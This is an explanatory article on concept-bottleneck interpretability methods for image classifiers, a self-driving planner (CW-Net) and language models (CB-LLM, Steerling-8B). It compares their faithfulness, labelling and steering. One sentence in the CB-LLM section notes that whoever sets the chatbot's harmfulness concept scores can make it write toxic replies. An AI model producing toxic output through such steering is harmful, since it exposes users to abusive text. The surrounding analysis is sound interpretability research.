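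After selecting the concepts, Stammer and colleagues train the final label predictor with nested dropout. At each training step, they pick a random number *l*, keep the first *l* concepts in the order they were selected, and set the rest to zero, so the predictor learns to give a reasonable answer from the first 5 concepts, the first 50, or the whole list.

When in use, the model can add concepts one at a time and stop once the probability of its top answer passes a threshold. That probability passed 90% after two active concepts for a photograph of a gorilla and after three for one of a boxer dog. For a harder photograph of a polar bear, it took 5 active concepts to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%.

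The table gives results for six image datasets. The third column is the student's balanced accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points. Consistency measures the similarity in meaning between the inputs that most strongly activate each concept, for image patches and for whole images. Higher is better.

| Dataset | Concepts | Accuracy against teacher | Consistency, patches | Consistency, images |
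|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 34 | +0.3 | 0.442 | 0.324 |
| Ten dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 0.341 | 0.105 |
| Fifteen machines | 110 | +0.3 | 0.399 | 0.234 |
| Twenty animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 0.431 | 0.325 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 0.274 | 0.158 |
| Seven skin lesions | 447 | −2.2 | 0.288 | 0.088 |

AnyBottle used fewer concepts than four earlier methods on all but one dataset, and its whole-image consistency was higher in 22 of 24 comparisons.

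On skin lesions, the student needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its own final accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. On Imagenette, the dog breeds and the mixed set, 27 or fewer were enough for 90%. Stammer and colleagues attribute the larger number to the difficulty of the task, its unbalanced classes and a weak teacher. The concept pool may also suit skin lesions poorly, since without the adjustment to the task, the student fell 12.4 points behind the teacher instead of 2.2. M-CBM needed only 73 concepts for the same seven diagnoses, perhaps because De Santis and colleagues had trained its backbone on skin lesions.

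Stammer and colleagues also tried choosing concepts from the pool at random. On average, the student then needed 231 concepts instead of 145, and its accuracy was 2.1 points below the teacher's instead of 0.4. On Imagenette, however, 185 random concepts were enough to match the teacher's accuracy. Accuracy is a poor test of the concepts when the list is long enough, as with the random directions in post-hoc CBMs. On easy tasks, AnyBottle's selection mainly makes the list shorter and more consistent.

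### Matching a teacher's outputs

An earlier method, SurroCBM, is explicitly trained to match the answers of black-box models. Pan and colleagues tested it on images of three handwritten digits, each 0, 1 or 5. The model learns six numbers that describe an image and a decoder that redraws the image from them. To interpret one of the numbers, a person varies it and watches what changes in the drawing. One number controlled the third digit. Small decision trees predict the black boxes' answers from the numbers relevant to each task.

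The decoder can also produce new training images, which the black box labels. Training on these images raised SurroCBM's accuracy in reproducing the black box's answers from 88.2% to 94.5% on the task of telling whether the last two digits matched. For the sum of all three digits, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 73.2%, so the tree's answer still differed from the black box's more than a quarter of the time.

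Two models can also agree on the top answer while their probabilities differ greatly. Suppose a teacher gives a photograph probabilities of 0.6 for "dog", 0.3 for "wolf" and 0.1 for "cat", while the concept model gives 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Both answer "dog", but they rank the alternatives differently. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) includes the other classes by taking half the sum of the absolute differences, here (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2. The result is 0 for identical probabilities and at most 1. The paper also compares the class totals before they are converted to probabilities.

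Their measure, SURF, uses only what the explanation gives the reader. It multiplies each concept score by that concept's stated importance for a class, adds up the results, and compares the sum with the network's own total. Some older measures rebuilt the activations from the concept scores and passed them through the original last layer. These measures didn't use the stated importances, so the importances could be wrong without affecting the result.

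To test SURF, Kumar and Ahuja used the exact directions from a classifier's last layer as concepts but replaced their importances with random numbers. This explanation still gave the network's top answer for 97.5% of images, but the distance between its probabilities and the network's was 0.862, close to the maximum.

Kumar and Ahuja then evaluated seven methods that find concepts in existing networks without human labels, allowing each about five concepts per class. On a task with 101 kinds of object, an SAE came closest to the original ResNet-50. It gave the same top answer for 99.2% of images, and its distance of 0.195 was about the same as in the dog and wolf example. When they repeated the test on two other networks, the SAE was again the closest in its class totals. But it gave the same top answer for only 62.4% and 72.0% of images, so we can't assume that an SAE faithful to one network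 will be as faithful to another.

Kumar and Ahuja distinguish these methods from CBMs, which replace the original network instead of explaining it. They didn't test M-CBM or AnyBottle, but their criticism applies if someone presents either model as an explanation of the original network. De Santis and colleagues ask whether M-CBM can serve as an interpretable approximation of the black box, but they mainly compare accuracy, and two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of inputs.

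AnyBottle has a stronger claim to fidelity because it chooses concepts by how well they account for the teacher's outputs across all classes. But its final label predictor learns from the true labels, which can make its predictions differ from the teacher's. This happened in a test on sentences from biomedical abstracts, where the teacher was a small language model prompted to classify them. The teacher's balanced accuracy was about 28% and the student's was 44%, so the student can't have been a close copy.

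Stammer and colleagues warn that AnyBottle selects concepts for agreement with the teacher, not correctness. If the teacher recognises chainsaws by sawdust, AnyBottle may select "sawdust", and a short list of concepts should make this easier to notice. A researcher would have to edit the sawdust out of photographs and check whether the teacher's output changes to find out whether the teacher uses it.

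### Features that are hard to name

AnyBottle names its concepts only after selecting them, so it can put more effort into naming each one. An automated agent called MAIA examines the images that activate a concept, then runs experiments, such as recolouring an object or generating a new picture, to check whether the concept still responds. MAIA can run up to 25 rounds of experiments per concept, which would be impractical for all 8,192 units.

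The names can still be wrong. MAIA called one Imagenette concept "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activate it seem to show the handle of a chainsaw. The feature consistently responds to gripped mechanical parts, so the name is too narrow. Other features are themselves inconsistent. The skin-lesion concept "pale normal skin with fine light micro-texture" responds to images that vary a lot, so it is hard to say what should count as an example. M-CBM had a similar problem with skin lesions, where GPT-4.1 named some features after skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that the highlighting around the moles caused this.

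For text, Stammer and colleagues measured how well descriptions fit the concepts. A language model described each concept in one sentence, based on the documents that activated it most, and then used only that sentence to predict how strongly other documents would activate the concept. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.47 for news articles and 0.53 for biomedical sentences, where 1 would be perfect. For the concepts selected with the prompted teachers, it was 0.09 and 0.15.

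A name that fits only partly can mislead a user who corrects the model. A user who sees a high score for "fuel nozzle" on a photograph of a chainsaw would reasonably set it to zero. That would remove evidence about the handle, which may have been helping the model answer correctly.

A bad name has a different effect in M-CBM, which trains a new detector for whatever the name describes. If GPT-4.1 had called the handle feature "fuel nozzle" and then labelled images for fuel nozzles, the concept layer would have learned to detect fuel nozzles. The user's correction would then make sense, but the model would have lost the handle feature that the original network used.

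In a test on the bird data, De Santis and colleagues replaced 5 of the 25 reference images for each concept with images of a different concept. GPT-4.1 wrongly marked the target concept as present in 23.2% of images that showed only the different concept, compared with 19.8% of ordinary negative images, a difference that could be due to chance. Its labels seem to depend mainly on the concept's name, so bad reference images have little effect on them, but the references may also do little to correct a bad name. Even on the original bird attributes, which people named, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels only 69.5% of the time using grids and 74.0% when it saw one image at a time, although some of the disagreement comes from errors in the human labels.

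## CW-Net: concept explanations in a self-driving car

Researchers at MIT and Motional, a self-driving car company, built the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) to help people predict what a self-driving car will do. CW-Net shows concepts to a person in the moving car, whereas most of the concept models described so far classify photographs, and their users can study the answers for as long as necessary. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) described an early version, and the final paper appeared in *Nature* on 2 September 2026.

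### How the wrapper joins the planner

The planner is the software that determines where a self-driving car goes next. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, a planner based on machine learning condenses data from cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) into a summary of the surroundings. It then outputs a trajectory, the path for the car to follow.

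The researchers insert a concept layer in the middle of this network. It reads the planner's activations and scores driving concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". In the main version of the design, according to The Rundown's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, these scores feed into the planner's final stage, which rates the possible trajectories. The same scores appear on a display next to the planned trajectory. In simplified form, the chain is

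*x* → *a* = *f*(*x*) → *ĉ* = *g*(*a*) → *s*(*t*) = *h*(*ĉ*, *t*)

where *t* is a possible trajectory and *s*(*t*) is its rating. The planner chooses the trajectory with the highest rating.

Suppose the only concept is "approaching stopped vehicle", with a score *q* between 0 and 1, and the car has two possible trajectories, "stop" and "continue". The final stage rates "stop" at 1 and "continue" at 2 − 4*q* (invented figures), and the car follows the trajectory with the higher rating. If *q* is 0.9, "continue" gets −1.6 and the car stops. If an engineer changes *q* to 0.1, "continue" gets 1.6 and the car drives on. The driver sees the same *q* that the final stage uses to choose the trajectory.

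If the concept layer only ran in parallel, as a probe does, the driver would see the same 0.9, but changing that value would not make the car move.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) calls CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the final stage acts only on the named concepts. That structure doesn't rule out leakage. "Close to cyclist" doesn't specify which side the cyclist is on or how fast the cyclist is moving, and a planner needs both facts to choose a safe path. Unless other concepts supply these details, they can reach the final stage only through leakage or a side channel.

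### Concept labels and driving performance

The researchers trained the concept layer on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each with several labelled concepts. People can't have labelled many of these by hand. At 4.3 seconds per label, the time one user took to answer a question about a bird's bill, labelling one concept in every scene would take about 155,000 hours. Software could do it much faster, for example by marking "close to cyclist" whenever the recorded distance to a cyclist is below some limit. Such labels would be consistent, but the limit would determine what "close" meant.

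Training on that many scenes didn't make the scores fully reliable. The Rundown reports that the paper's supplementary results show errors in concept classification, so a high score doesn't prove that the named thing is on the road. As with the synthetic shapes, overall accuracy can also be high even when the detector does poorly on rare concepts. It is more useful for a safety driver to know how many nearby cyclists the detector misses and how often it reports one that isn't there.

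The researchers designed CW-Net to imitate the planner's decisions so that the wrapper wouldn't make the car drive worse. Tomov reports that driving performance differed by less than 1% in a benchmark against leading driving algorithms. On this measure, the concepts reduced performance much less than they did in most of the image classifiers in earlier sections.

That figure is an average, and the stops that puzzle safety drivers are rare. A wrapped planner could brake wrongly at a junction where the original would not, and the average would barely change. MIT News describes the original model as unaltered. That can be true of its weights, but a final stage that uses concepts now makes the choice. The concepts therefore explain the wrapped planner's choices, but not necessarily the original's.

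### Two stops that drivers misunderstood

The researchers installed CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and tested it on a private track with a safety driver at the wheel. They deliberately used an older, experimental planner that drove competitively but had known gaps for the explanations to reveal.

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. But the display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no stopped vehicle. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. Tomov attributes the stops to the planner's training data, which led it to respond as if a vehicle were stopped ahead, and says the explanation helped the team resolve the problem.

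In the second test, the car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the driver took this as a sign that the planner had accounted for the cyclist. But the score for the cyclist concept was low. After noticing this, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist.

A later investigation showed that the caution was justified. The planner had been choosing trajectories that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car each time. MIT News attributes this to a model that wasn't set up to detect the cyclist. The Rundown reports more specifically that the car's perception system did detect the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't configured to receive that information.

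This case shows an advantage of reading concepts from the planner's activations. Because the cyclist was in plain view, a separate cyclist detector connected to the cameras would probably have given a high score and reinforced the driver's mistaken belief. CW-Net's score was low because it depended on what had reached the planner.

A low score can also occur when the concept layer fails to recognise a cyclist that the planner is taking into account. The driver would see the same display in either case, and only the later investigation could tell the two explanations apart. Being more careful was the right response to both, but an engineer who wants to repair the car has to know which one is true.

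### Whether people predict the car better

In track tests of a few situations, the researchers compared what a driver believed before and after seeing the concepts. To test the explanations on more people, they ran online studies with driving situations recorded in Las Vegas.

One of the published studies included nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another included 99 participants, after excluding those who failed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering. This is a fairer test than comparing the concepts with no information, because any extra display might make people watch the car more closely.

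The concepts helped people predict what the car would do, including during surprising events in the 99-person study. Surprising events matter most for safety, since routine driving is easy to predict. MIT News describes the improvement as significant, but statistical significance doesn't measure how large it was.

Some of the improvement over showing speed and steering may come from extra information about the road rather than from insight into the planner. Speed and steering describe how the car is moving, while "approaching stopped vehicle" also describes the road ahead. Researchers could test this by showing another group the same kinds of concepts from a detector with no connection to the planner. If that group predicted the car's behavior equally well, the link to the planner would have added nothing to their predictions. The cyclist case suggests that the link matters most when the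 planner misses something people can see for themselves.

### Whether the displayed concept caused the action

People can use a concept to predict what the car will do even if the concept has no effect on the car's actions. For example, drivers who see brake lights expect the car ahead to slow down, though the lights don't slow it. So people's better predictions are not evidence that the displayed concepts caused the car's actions.

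The 99-person study can't provide such evidence in any case. A human was driving in its road recordings, so no concept score can have caused the car's movements. "Approaching stopped vehicle" is still a good reason to expect braking, even when a human is driving.

Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but in the cyclist case the car was braked by the emergency system, which is outside the planner, and no concept triggered it. The causal guarantee covers only the trajectory that the planner chooses, which another system can override. The display was useful in this test because it cast doubt on the driver's explanation, and a parallel concept layer could have done the same.

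The cone test comes closer to establishing a cause. The car stopped without the cone, so the cone wasn't necessary for the stop. This rules out the driver's explanation but doesn't confirm the one on the display, because something else at that spot could have caused both the high concept score and the stop. The more direct test is to intervene on the concept. This would mean setting "approaching stopped vehicle" to a low value with the car in the same place and checking whether the planner still stops the car.

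Even a successful intervention would not show where the mistake began. In the main design, the final stage acts on the concept scores, so an error in the concept layer can make the car stop. The false detection of a stopped vehicle could have come from the planner's activations, as Tomov's account suggests, or from the wrapper's reading of them. Running the original planner without the wrapper at the same spot would help to determine which. If the car still stopped, the wrapper probably hadn't introduced the error.

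The strongest support for the causal claim is thus the architecture itself, which makes the planner's final stage use the concept scores.

### From a test track to ordinary driving

The researchers call CW-Net a proof of concept. They tested it in only a few scenarios and with one type of planner. That planner had known gaps, which made it a good subject for explanations, but a more mature planner may make fewer mistakes that a short list of concepts can describe. According to MIT News, future work could include adding more concepts and trying other designs and training methods.

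The display also takes attention away from the road. According to The Rundown, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and the researchers warn that a production car's interface must avoid distracting people. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres for each second the driver spends reading. Online participants don't have to control a car while they read, so their results don't show whether a driver would understand a warning in time to act on it. It is also unknown whether CW-Net would reduce crashes.

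An engineer reviewing a recorded drive has no such time pressure and can test an explanation before trusting it, as the researchers did by removing the cone.

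## Concept layers in language models: CB-LLM and Steerling-8B

CW-Net's planner does one job, which a short list of concepts can partly describe, but a language model may write about tenancy law in one reply and football in the next. It picks each token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000 tokens. No list of named concepts covers everything those choices depend on, so a concept layer for text generation needs another path for the remaining information. The more the model relies on that path, the less of its output the named concepts explain.

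In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues introduce CB-LLM, a method for adding a concept layer to an existing language model. They presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. One version classifies text and the other generates it.

### Labelling text by similarity

For the classifier, Sun and colleagues query ChatGPT once per class for concepts that belong to that class. For Yelp, a dataset of positive and negative reviews, this produced 248 concepts, including "overpriced" and "amazing flavors". Asking a language model about every concept in every text would cost too much. For example, DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, has 560,000 training texts and 476 concepts, so it would require 266,560,000 questions.

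CB-LLM labels texts with a sentence embedding model instead of a language model. The embedding model is a small network that turns a phrase or a passage into a vector. The label for a concept is the dot product of its vector and the text's vector, much as CLIP scores a phrase against an image. Labelling took about 1.6 hours on the largest datasets, whereas labelling 1,000 texts with a language model took 8.8 hours.

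Similarity scores contain many errors, so a second step corrects them using the class labels. If *s* is the similarity between a text and a concept, the corrected label is

*s*, if *s* > 0 and ChatGPT listed the concept for the text's true class

0, otherwise

Suppose a negative review praises the lobster but complains about the bill. The concept "amazing flavors" might have a similarity of 0.4 to the review, but ChatGPT listed that concept for positive reviews, so the correction sets its label to 0. The correction removes many errors, but here it erases the true information that the reviewer liked the food. It also puts the review's sentiment label into the concept labels, as the majority vote did with the species label for birds.

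The backbone and the concept layer then learn together to match the labels. A ReLU sets negative concept scores to zero, because a negative score could mean either that a concept is absent or that its opposite is present. The label predictor is linear and has few weights.

The table shows accuracy with RoBERTa, a small language model, as the backbone. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, and AG News contains news articles on four topics. The baseline combines two earlier methods and uses labels from a language model for 1,000 texts per dataset.

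| Model | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa, no concepts | 94.62% | 97.78% | 95.08% | 99.17% |
| Baseline with language-model labels | 92.70% | 95.34% | 89.72% | 98.43% |
| CB-LLM, uncorrected labels | 90.12% | 93.12% | 90.09% | 98.31% |
| CB-LLM, corrected labels | 94.07% | 98.06% | 94.53% | 99.28% |

The correction closes almost all of the accuracy gap with the ordinary model. But labels that contain the answer would raise accuracy even if they described the texts no better, so the gain doesn't show that the concept scores improved.

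Crowd workers provided more direct evidence by rating how well each concept's name fitted the texts that scored highest for it. CB-LLM averaged 4.12 out of 5 and the baseline averaged 2.75, although the two tied at 3.47 on SST2. Like the ratings for Label-Free CBM, these ratings cover only the highest-scoring examples.

A user can also delete a concept from the classifier. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced", the classifier's prediction changed from negative to positive for 2,726 Yelp reviews. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of these reviews, or 79%, clearly expressed that concept. The other 564 may have been about something else, which would mean the "overpriced" score also reflected other complaints.

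### A text generator with unnamed neurons

In their text-generation model, Sun and colleagues use Meta's language model Llama 3 8B as the backbone and place a layer of unnamed neurons beside the concept layer. A linear output layer takes both layers as input and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

The unnamed neurons are a side channel, and the output layer can learn to rely on them and ignore the concepts. To prevent this, Sun and colleagues add a small linear classifier that tries to predict the concept from the unnamed neurons. The classifier learns to predict well, while the unnamed neurons learn to make its predictions useless by lowering

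*L* = Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* runs over the probabilities that the classifier gives to the concepts. With four news topics, *L* is about −0.17 if the classifier gives one topic 97% and the others 1% each. It reaches its minimum of −1.39 when every topic gets 25%, which means the classifier has learned nothing about the topic. After training, the designers discard the classifier.

The concepts in these experiments are the datasets' classes, so the AG News model has only four. To steer the model, Sun and colleagues set one concept's score to 100 and the others to 0. They then had the model generate 100 tokens without a prompt and used another classifier to check whether the text matched the concept. Perplexity measures how poorly an ordinary Llama 3 predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

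| Dataset | Concept detection | Steering success, ordinary training | Steering success, adversarial training | Perplexity, fine-tuned Llama 3 | Perplexity, CB-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 96.38% | 57% | 82% | 84.70 | 116.22 |
| Yelp | 98.55% | 69% | 95% | 6.62 | 13.03 |
| AG News | 94.39% | 52% | 85% | 12.52 | 18.25 |
| DBpedia | 99.24% | 21% | 76% | 41.50 | 37.59 |

The model trained without the adversarial step detected concepts just as well, with 94.18% accuracy on AG News, but steering it worked much less often. Its concept scores were accurate but had little influence on the text, a problem that testing only concept detection would have missed.

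Sun and colleagues consider the perplexities similar, because text that isn't fluent can reach about 500. The perplexity for Yelp is still almost double the ordinary model's.

They also built a chatbot with four concepts. Two detect whether a request is harmless or harmful, and the other two control whether the reply is harmless or toxic. It detected toxic requests with 99.96% accuracy, and steering its replies worked 91% of the time. Whoever sets the concept scores can also make the chatbot write toxic replies.

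Four concepts explain very little about each word. A high score for "sport" makes "goal" more likely than "inflation", but it can't determine which team scored or where the verb goes. That information has to pass through the unnamed neurons. A more detailed explanation requires far more concepts, and therefore more labels.

### Atlas: concept labels for a trillion tokens

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, trained Steerling-8B with a concept layer from the start. It announced the release of the model's weights in February 2026 (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). Its technical report is *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. According to Guide Labs, the public code runs the model but doesn't include the training code, so outsiders can test the model but can't easily repeat its training. All the figures on Steerling-8B come from the company.

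Guide Labs built a system called Atlas to label the training text:

1. **Tags.** Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, read 44 million short passages and wrote 10 to 15 tags for each. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. **Concepts.** Software grouped tags with similar meanings into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral Small named the rest, and further steps merged near-duplicates. With 126 labels for tone, demographic references and alignment, which Guide Labs defined separately, the library has 33,732 concepts.
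3. **Labels.** A smaller network learned from 2.3 million passages to assign the concepts, then labelled 11 billion passages, or about 1.5 trillion tokens.

To check the labels, Guide Labs had Mistral Small rate how strongly each concept was present, on a scale from 1 (absent) through 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central). The concepts from the second step averaged 3.50. The smaller network's labels, which Steerling-8B learned from, averaged 2.94. Mistral Small also wrote the tags and named the concepts, so its ratings may repeat its own mistakes. On small samples from the first two steps, however, human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral Small did.

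Atlas records only the concepts it detects in a passage. Guide Labs describes the remaining concepts as unlabelled rather than absent, yet the formula for its concept loss gives them all the label 0. If Atlas fails to detect a concept that is in the passage, training lowers the score for that concept.

### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model can write a convincing name for a group of tags that have little in common. To test for this, Guide Labs gave people lists of words that are unusually frequent in passages with a given concept, as measured by

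lift = *P*(word | concept) / *P*(word)

If "tenant" makes up 0.2% of the words in passages about tenancy law and 0.001% of all words (invented figures), its lift is 200.

Nine people first saw the lists for 100 concepts without the concepts' names. They suggested a name for each list and rated whether it formed a recognisable concept. They found a clear concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27%, and little or none in 17%.

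Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Atlas names averaged 3.98 and the names written by people averaged 3.50. Names of concepts with similar embeddings averaged 2.72, and names of neighbours in a subject classification averaged 2.08, so the raters could tell a good name from a merely related one.

The study supports the way Atlas names its concepts, but it doesn't test Steerling-8B's concept scores, because the word lists come from labelled text, not from the model. A concept can be well named in the library while the model's score for it responds to something else.

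### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual

Steerling-8B's backbone is a diffusion language model. It starts with blanks and fills them in, several at a time and in any order, within blocks of 64 tokens. For each position, the backbone produces a hidden state *h*, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes *h* straight to its output layer. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

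*h* = *k̂* + *û* + ε

*k̂* = Σ*k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ and *û* = Σ*u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ

Here *k*ᵢ is the score of known concept *i*, between 0 and 1, and *K*ᵢ is a vector the model learns for that concept. The second sum has the same form but covers 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. The residual ε is the rest of *h*. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one token.

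People can try to name the unknown concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spelling, typing errors, and the word "you" in six languages. These names are hypotheses, like the names people give to the units of a sparse autoencoder. Steerling-8B isn't a CBM by Koh and colleagues' strict definition, because both the unknown concepts and the residual are side channels.

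Guide Labs adds four loss terms together during the main training:

- **The text loss** rewards correct predictions of the blanked-out tokens.
- **The concept loss** compares the known concept scores with the Atlas labels.
- **The reconstruction loss** trains *û* to match *h* minus the known part that the correct labels would give.
- **The independence loss** penalises *û* for varying together with *k̂*, so that the unknown concepts don't repeat what the known ones contain.

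Atlas labels whole passages, but the model scores single tokens. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that a concept appears at least once in the passage:

*P* = 1 − Π(1 − *k*ₜ)

where *k*ₜ is the concept's score at token *t*. In a passage of three tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, *P* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. A passage of 150 tokens that each score 0.01 gets an even higher *P*, 0.78. The loss can thus be low even if the model never identifies which words express the concept.

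To limit leakage, Guide Labs at first uses the Atlas labels instead of the model's own scores to compute the known part that goes to the output layer. It then gradually reduces its use of the labels to half the time. In a test with a smaller model, reducing label use to zero hardly changed the quality of the text but lowered a measure of how well the concept vectors fit their names from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. The final stage of Steerling-8B's training still reduces label use to zero, because no labels are available when people use the model. The finished model scored 3.77 on the same measure.

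### From a concept to a token

The output layer is linear, so the total for a token *y* is the sum of what each part contributes. With *W*ʸ for the output layer's weights for that token, the contribution of known concept *i* is

*k*ᵢ · (*K*ᵢ · *W*ʸ)

In an invented example with only two activations, the model has to continue "Before you start, read the …", and *h* is (1.4, 1.8). The output weights are (2, 1) for "lease" and (0, 2) for "game".

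| Part | Score | Vector | Contribution to "lease" | Contribution to "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known: "tenancy law" | 0.9 | (2, 1) | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| Known: "video games" | 0.1 | (−1, 2) | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| An unknown concept | 0.5 | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Residual | | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 4.6 | 3.6 |

If these were the only two tokens, the probability of "lease" would be 0.73. Setting the score for "tenancy law" to 0 lowers the totals to 0.1 and 1.8, and the probability of "lease" drops to 0.15. A user can calculate the effect of the edit in advance.

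This works only if the residual ε keeps its old value. Because ε is defined as *h* − *k̂* − *û*, recomputing it after the edit would cancel the change exactly. The three parts add up to the hidden state that the backbone already produced, so splitting *h* doesn't change the finished model's output until someone edits a part.

Guide Labs also traces outputs to the prompt and the training data, but the training-data trace is much weaker evidence. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the system retrieves passages with similar representations and doesn't establish that they influenced the answer, though the release announcement describes it as finding the data that "drove the output".

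### How much passes through the named concepts

To measure how much the model relies on its concept layer, Guide Labs adds up the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs:

concept contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

For "lease", this is (4.5 + 0.5) / 5.6, or 89%. For "game", it is (2.2 + 1.0) / 3.6, also 89%. But the known concepts account for 80% of the denominator for "lease" and only 61% for "game".

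Steerling-8B's average is 87.6% for known and unknown concepts combined, and the residual accounts for the other 12.4%. Guide Labs doesn't publish the known concepts' share separately, so readers can't tell whether the 33,732 named concepts account for most of that 87.6% or only a small part of it.

The measure can also be high when the known concepts are misleading. Suppose we reverse the vector for "tenancy law" to (−2, −1), so that the concept now counts against "lease", contributing −4.5. If the unknown part compensates by contributing 8.5, the total is still 4.6, and the concept contribution rises from 89% to 96%. The independence loss discourages this, because the unknown part would have to vary with the known one. Even so, a high percentage needs separate evidence that the concepts match their names.

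*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described the original design, which had no residual and passed only known and unknown concepts to the output layer. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in a smaller model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, the model scored 36% with the residual and about 31% without it.

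The February announcement describes a different test. Guide Labs removed the residual from the trained Steerling-8B, and this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The results are compatible, because training had randomly switched off parts of the residual, which makes a model less dependent on it. The test shows that the model can often do without the residual, but it doesn't measure the balance between named and unnamed concepts.

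### What the concept layer costs

Guide Labs trained diffusion models and ordinary left-to-right models of different sizes, with and without the concept layer. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Its share would fall below 1% in the largest models if the concept library didn't grow. The company hopes to expand the library to millions of concepts, which would raise the share again.

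With more computation, the text loss fell at least as fast in the models with concepts as in those without. Guide Labs concludes that interpretability worsens performance by a small amount that doesn't grow with scale. The concept models' rate of improvement partly reflects how badly the smallest ones did, since the concept library took up most of their parameters. Fitted curves give the concept models a lower final loss, so they would eventually overtake the ordinary models, but Guide Labs warns that the slopes are probably too steep.

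The small concept models covered roughly a 31-fold range of computation, and Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much as the largest. The curves still predicted its loss fairly well (2.61, against an actual 2.72). Its concept contribution was lower than the predicted 91.9%, so the full-sized model relied on its residual more than expected.

The next table compares Steerling-8B with other open models of similar size. Guide Labs took the other models' scores from their developers' reports and estimates that those models used 2 to 16 times as much computation as Steerling-8B. MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

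| Model | Average of seven benchmarks | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 45.9 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 48.2 | 17.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 65.4 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 64.3 | 46.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 65.9 | 70.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 63.7 | 67.5 |

Steerling-8B beats the two weakest models only because of GSM8K. Without it, Steerling-8B's average would be 52.9, behind LLaMA2 at 54.0 and DeepSeek at 54.6. Its GSM8K score was 14.0 before a final stage of training with more maths and code. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so the table can't show how much the concept layer lowers scores. Measuring that would require a second 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the same data without concepts.

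### Steering Steerling-8B

To make the model write about a concept, Guide Labs takes the concept's vector, rescales it to length 1, and adds a multiple of it to the hidden states at every blank position. It does this in several layers of the backbone, before the concept layer. Unlike an intervention on a concept score, this change passes through further nonlinear layers, so the exact arithmetic doesn't predict its result.

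In an example from *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), the model without steering continued the prompt "Things to know before you start" with advice on installing computer games. Nguyen tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, and a language model rated the results from 0 to 2. Steering raised the average score for expressing the concept from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the score for writing quality from 1.633 to 1.371.

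The technical report gives results for a separate test with 72 concepts, also rated from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the final stage, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before the final stage, concept named in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Before the final stage, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
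| After the final stage, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Naming the concept in the prompt produced better writing than steering did, and the best overall result, though steering expressed the concept more strongly. Guide Labs doesn't give a prompting result for the finished model, so we can't tell whether steering now does better overall than prompting.

Before the final stage, about a third of the concepts didn't respond to steering. Adding such a concept's vector to the hidden states, at any strength, left its score near zero. This can happen because the model uses separate weights to detect a concept and to express it. A small network computes the score *k*ᵢ from the hidden state, while the vector *K*ᵢ determines which tokens become more likely, so a concept's name can accurately describe only one of the two.

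Guide Labs fixed much of the problem by training the model to respond to steering. During four short phases, it added concept vectors to the hidden states and rewarded the model for raising the concept's score and choosing words with a high lift for that concept. The better steering results are useful, but because they come partly from direct training on the task, they are weak evidence that the model uses its concepts the same way when nobody is steering it.

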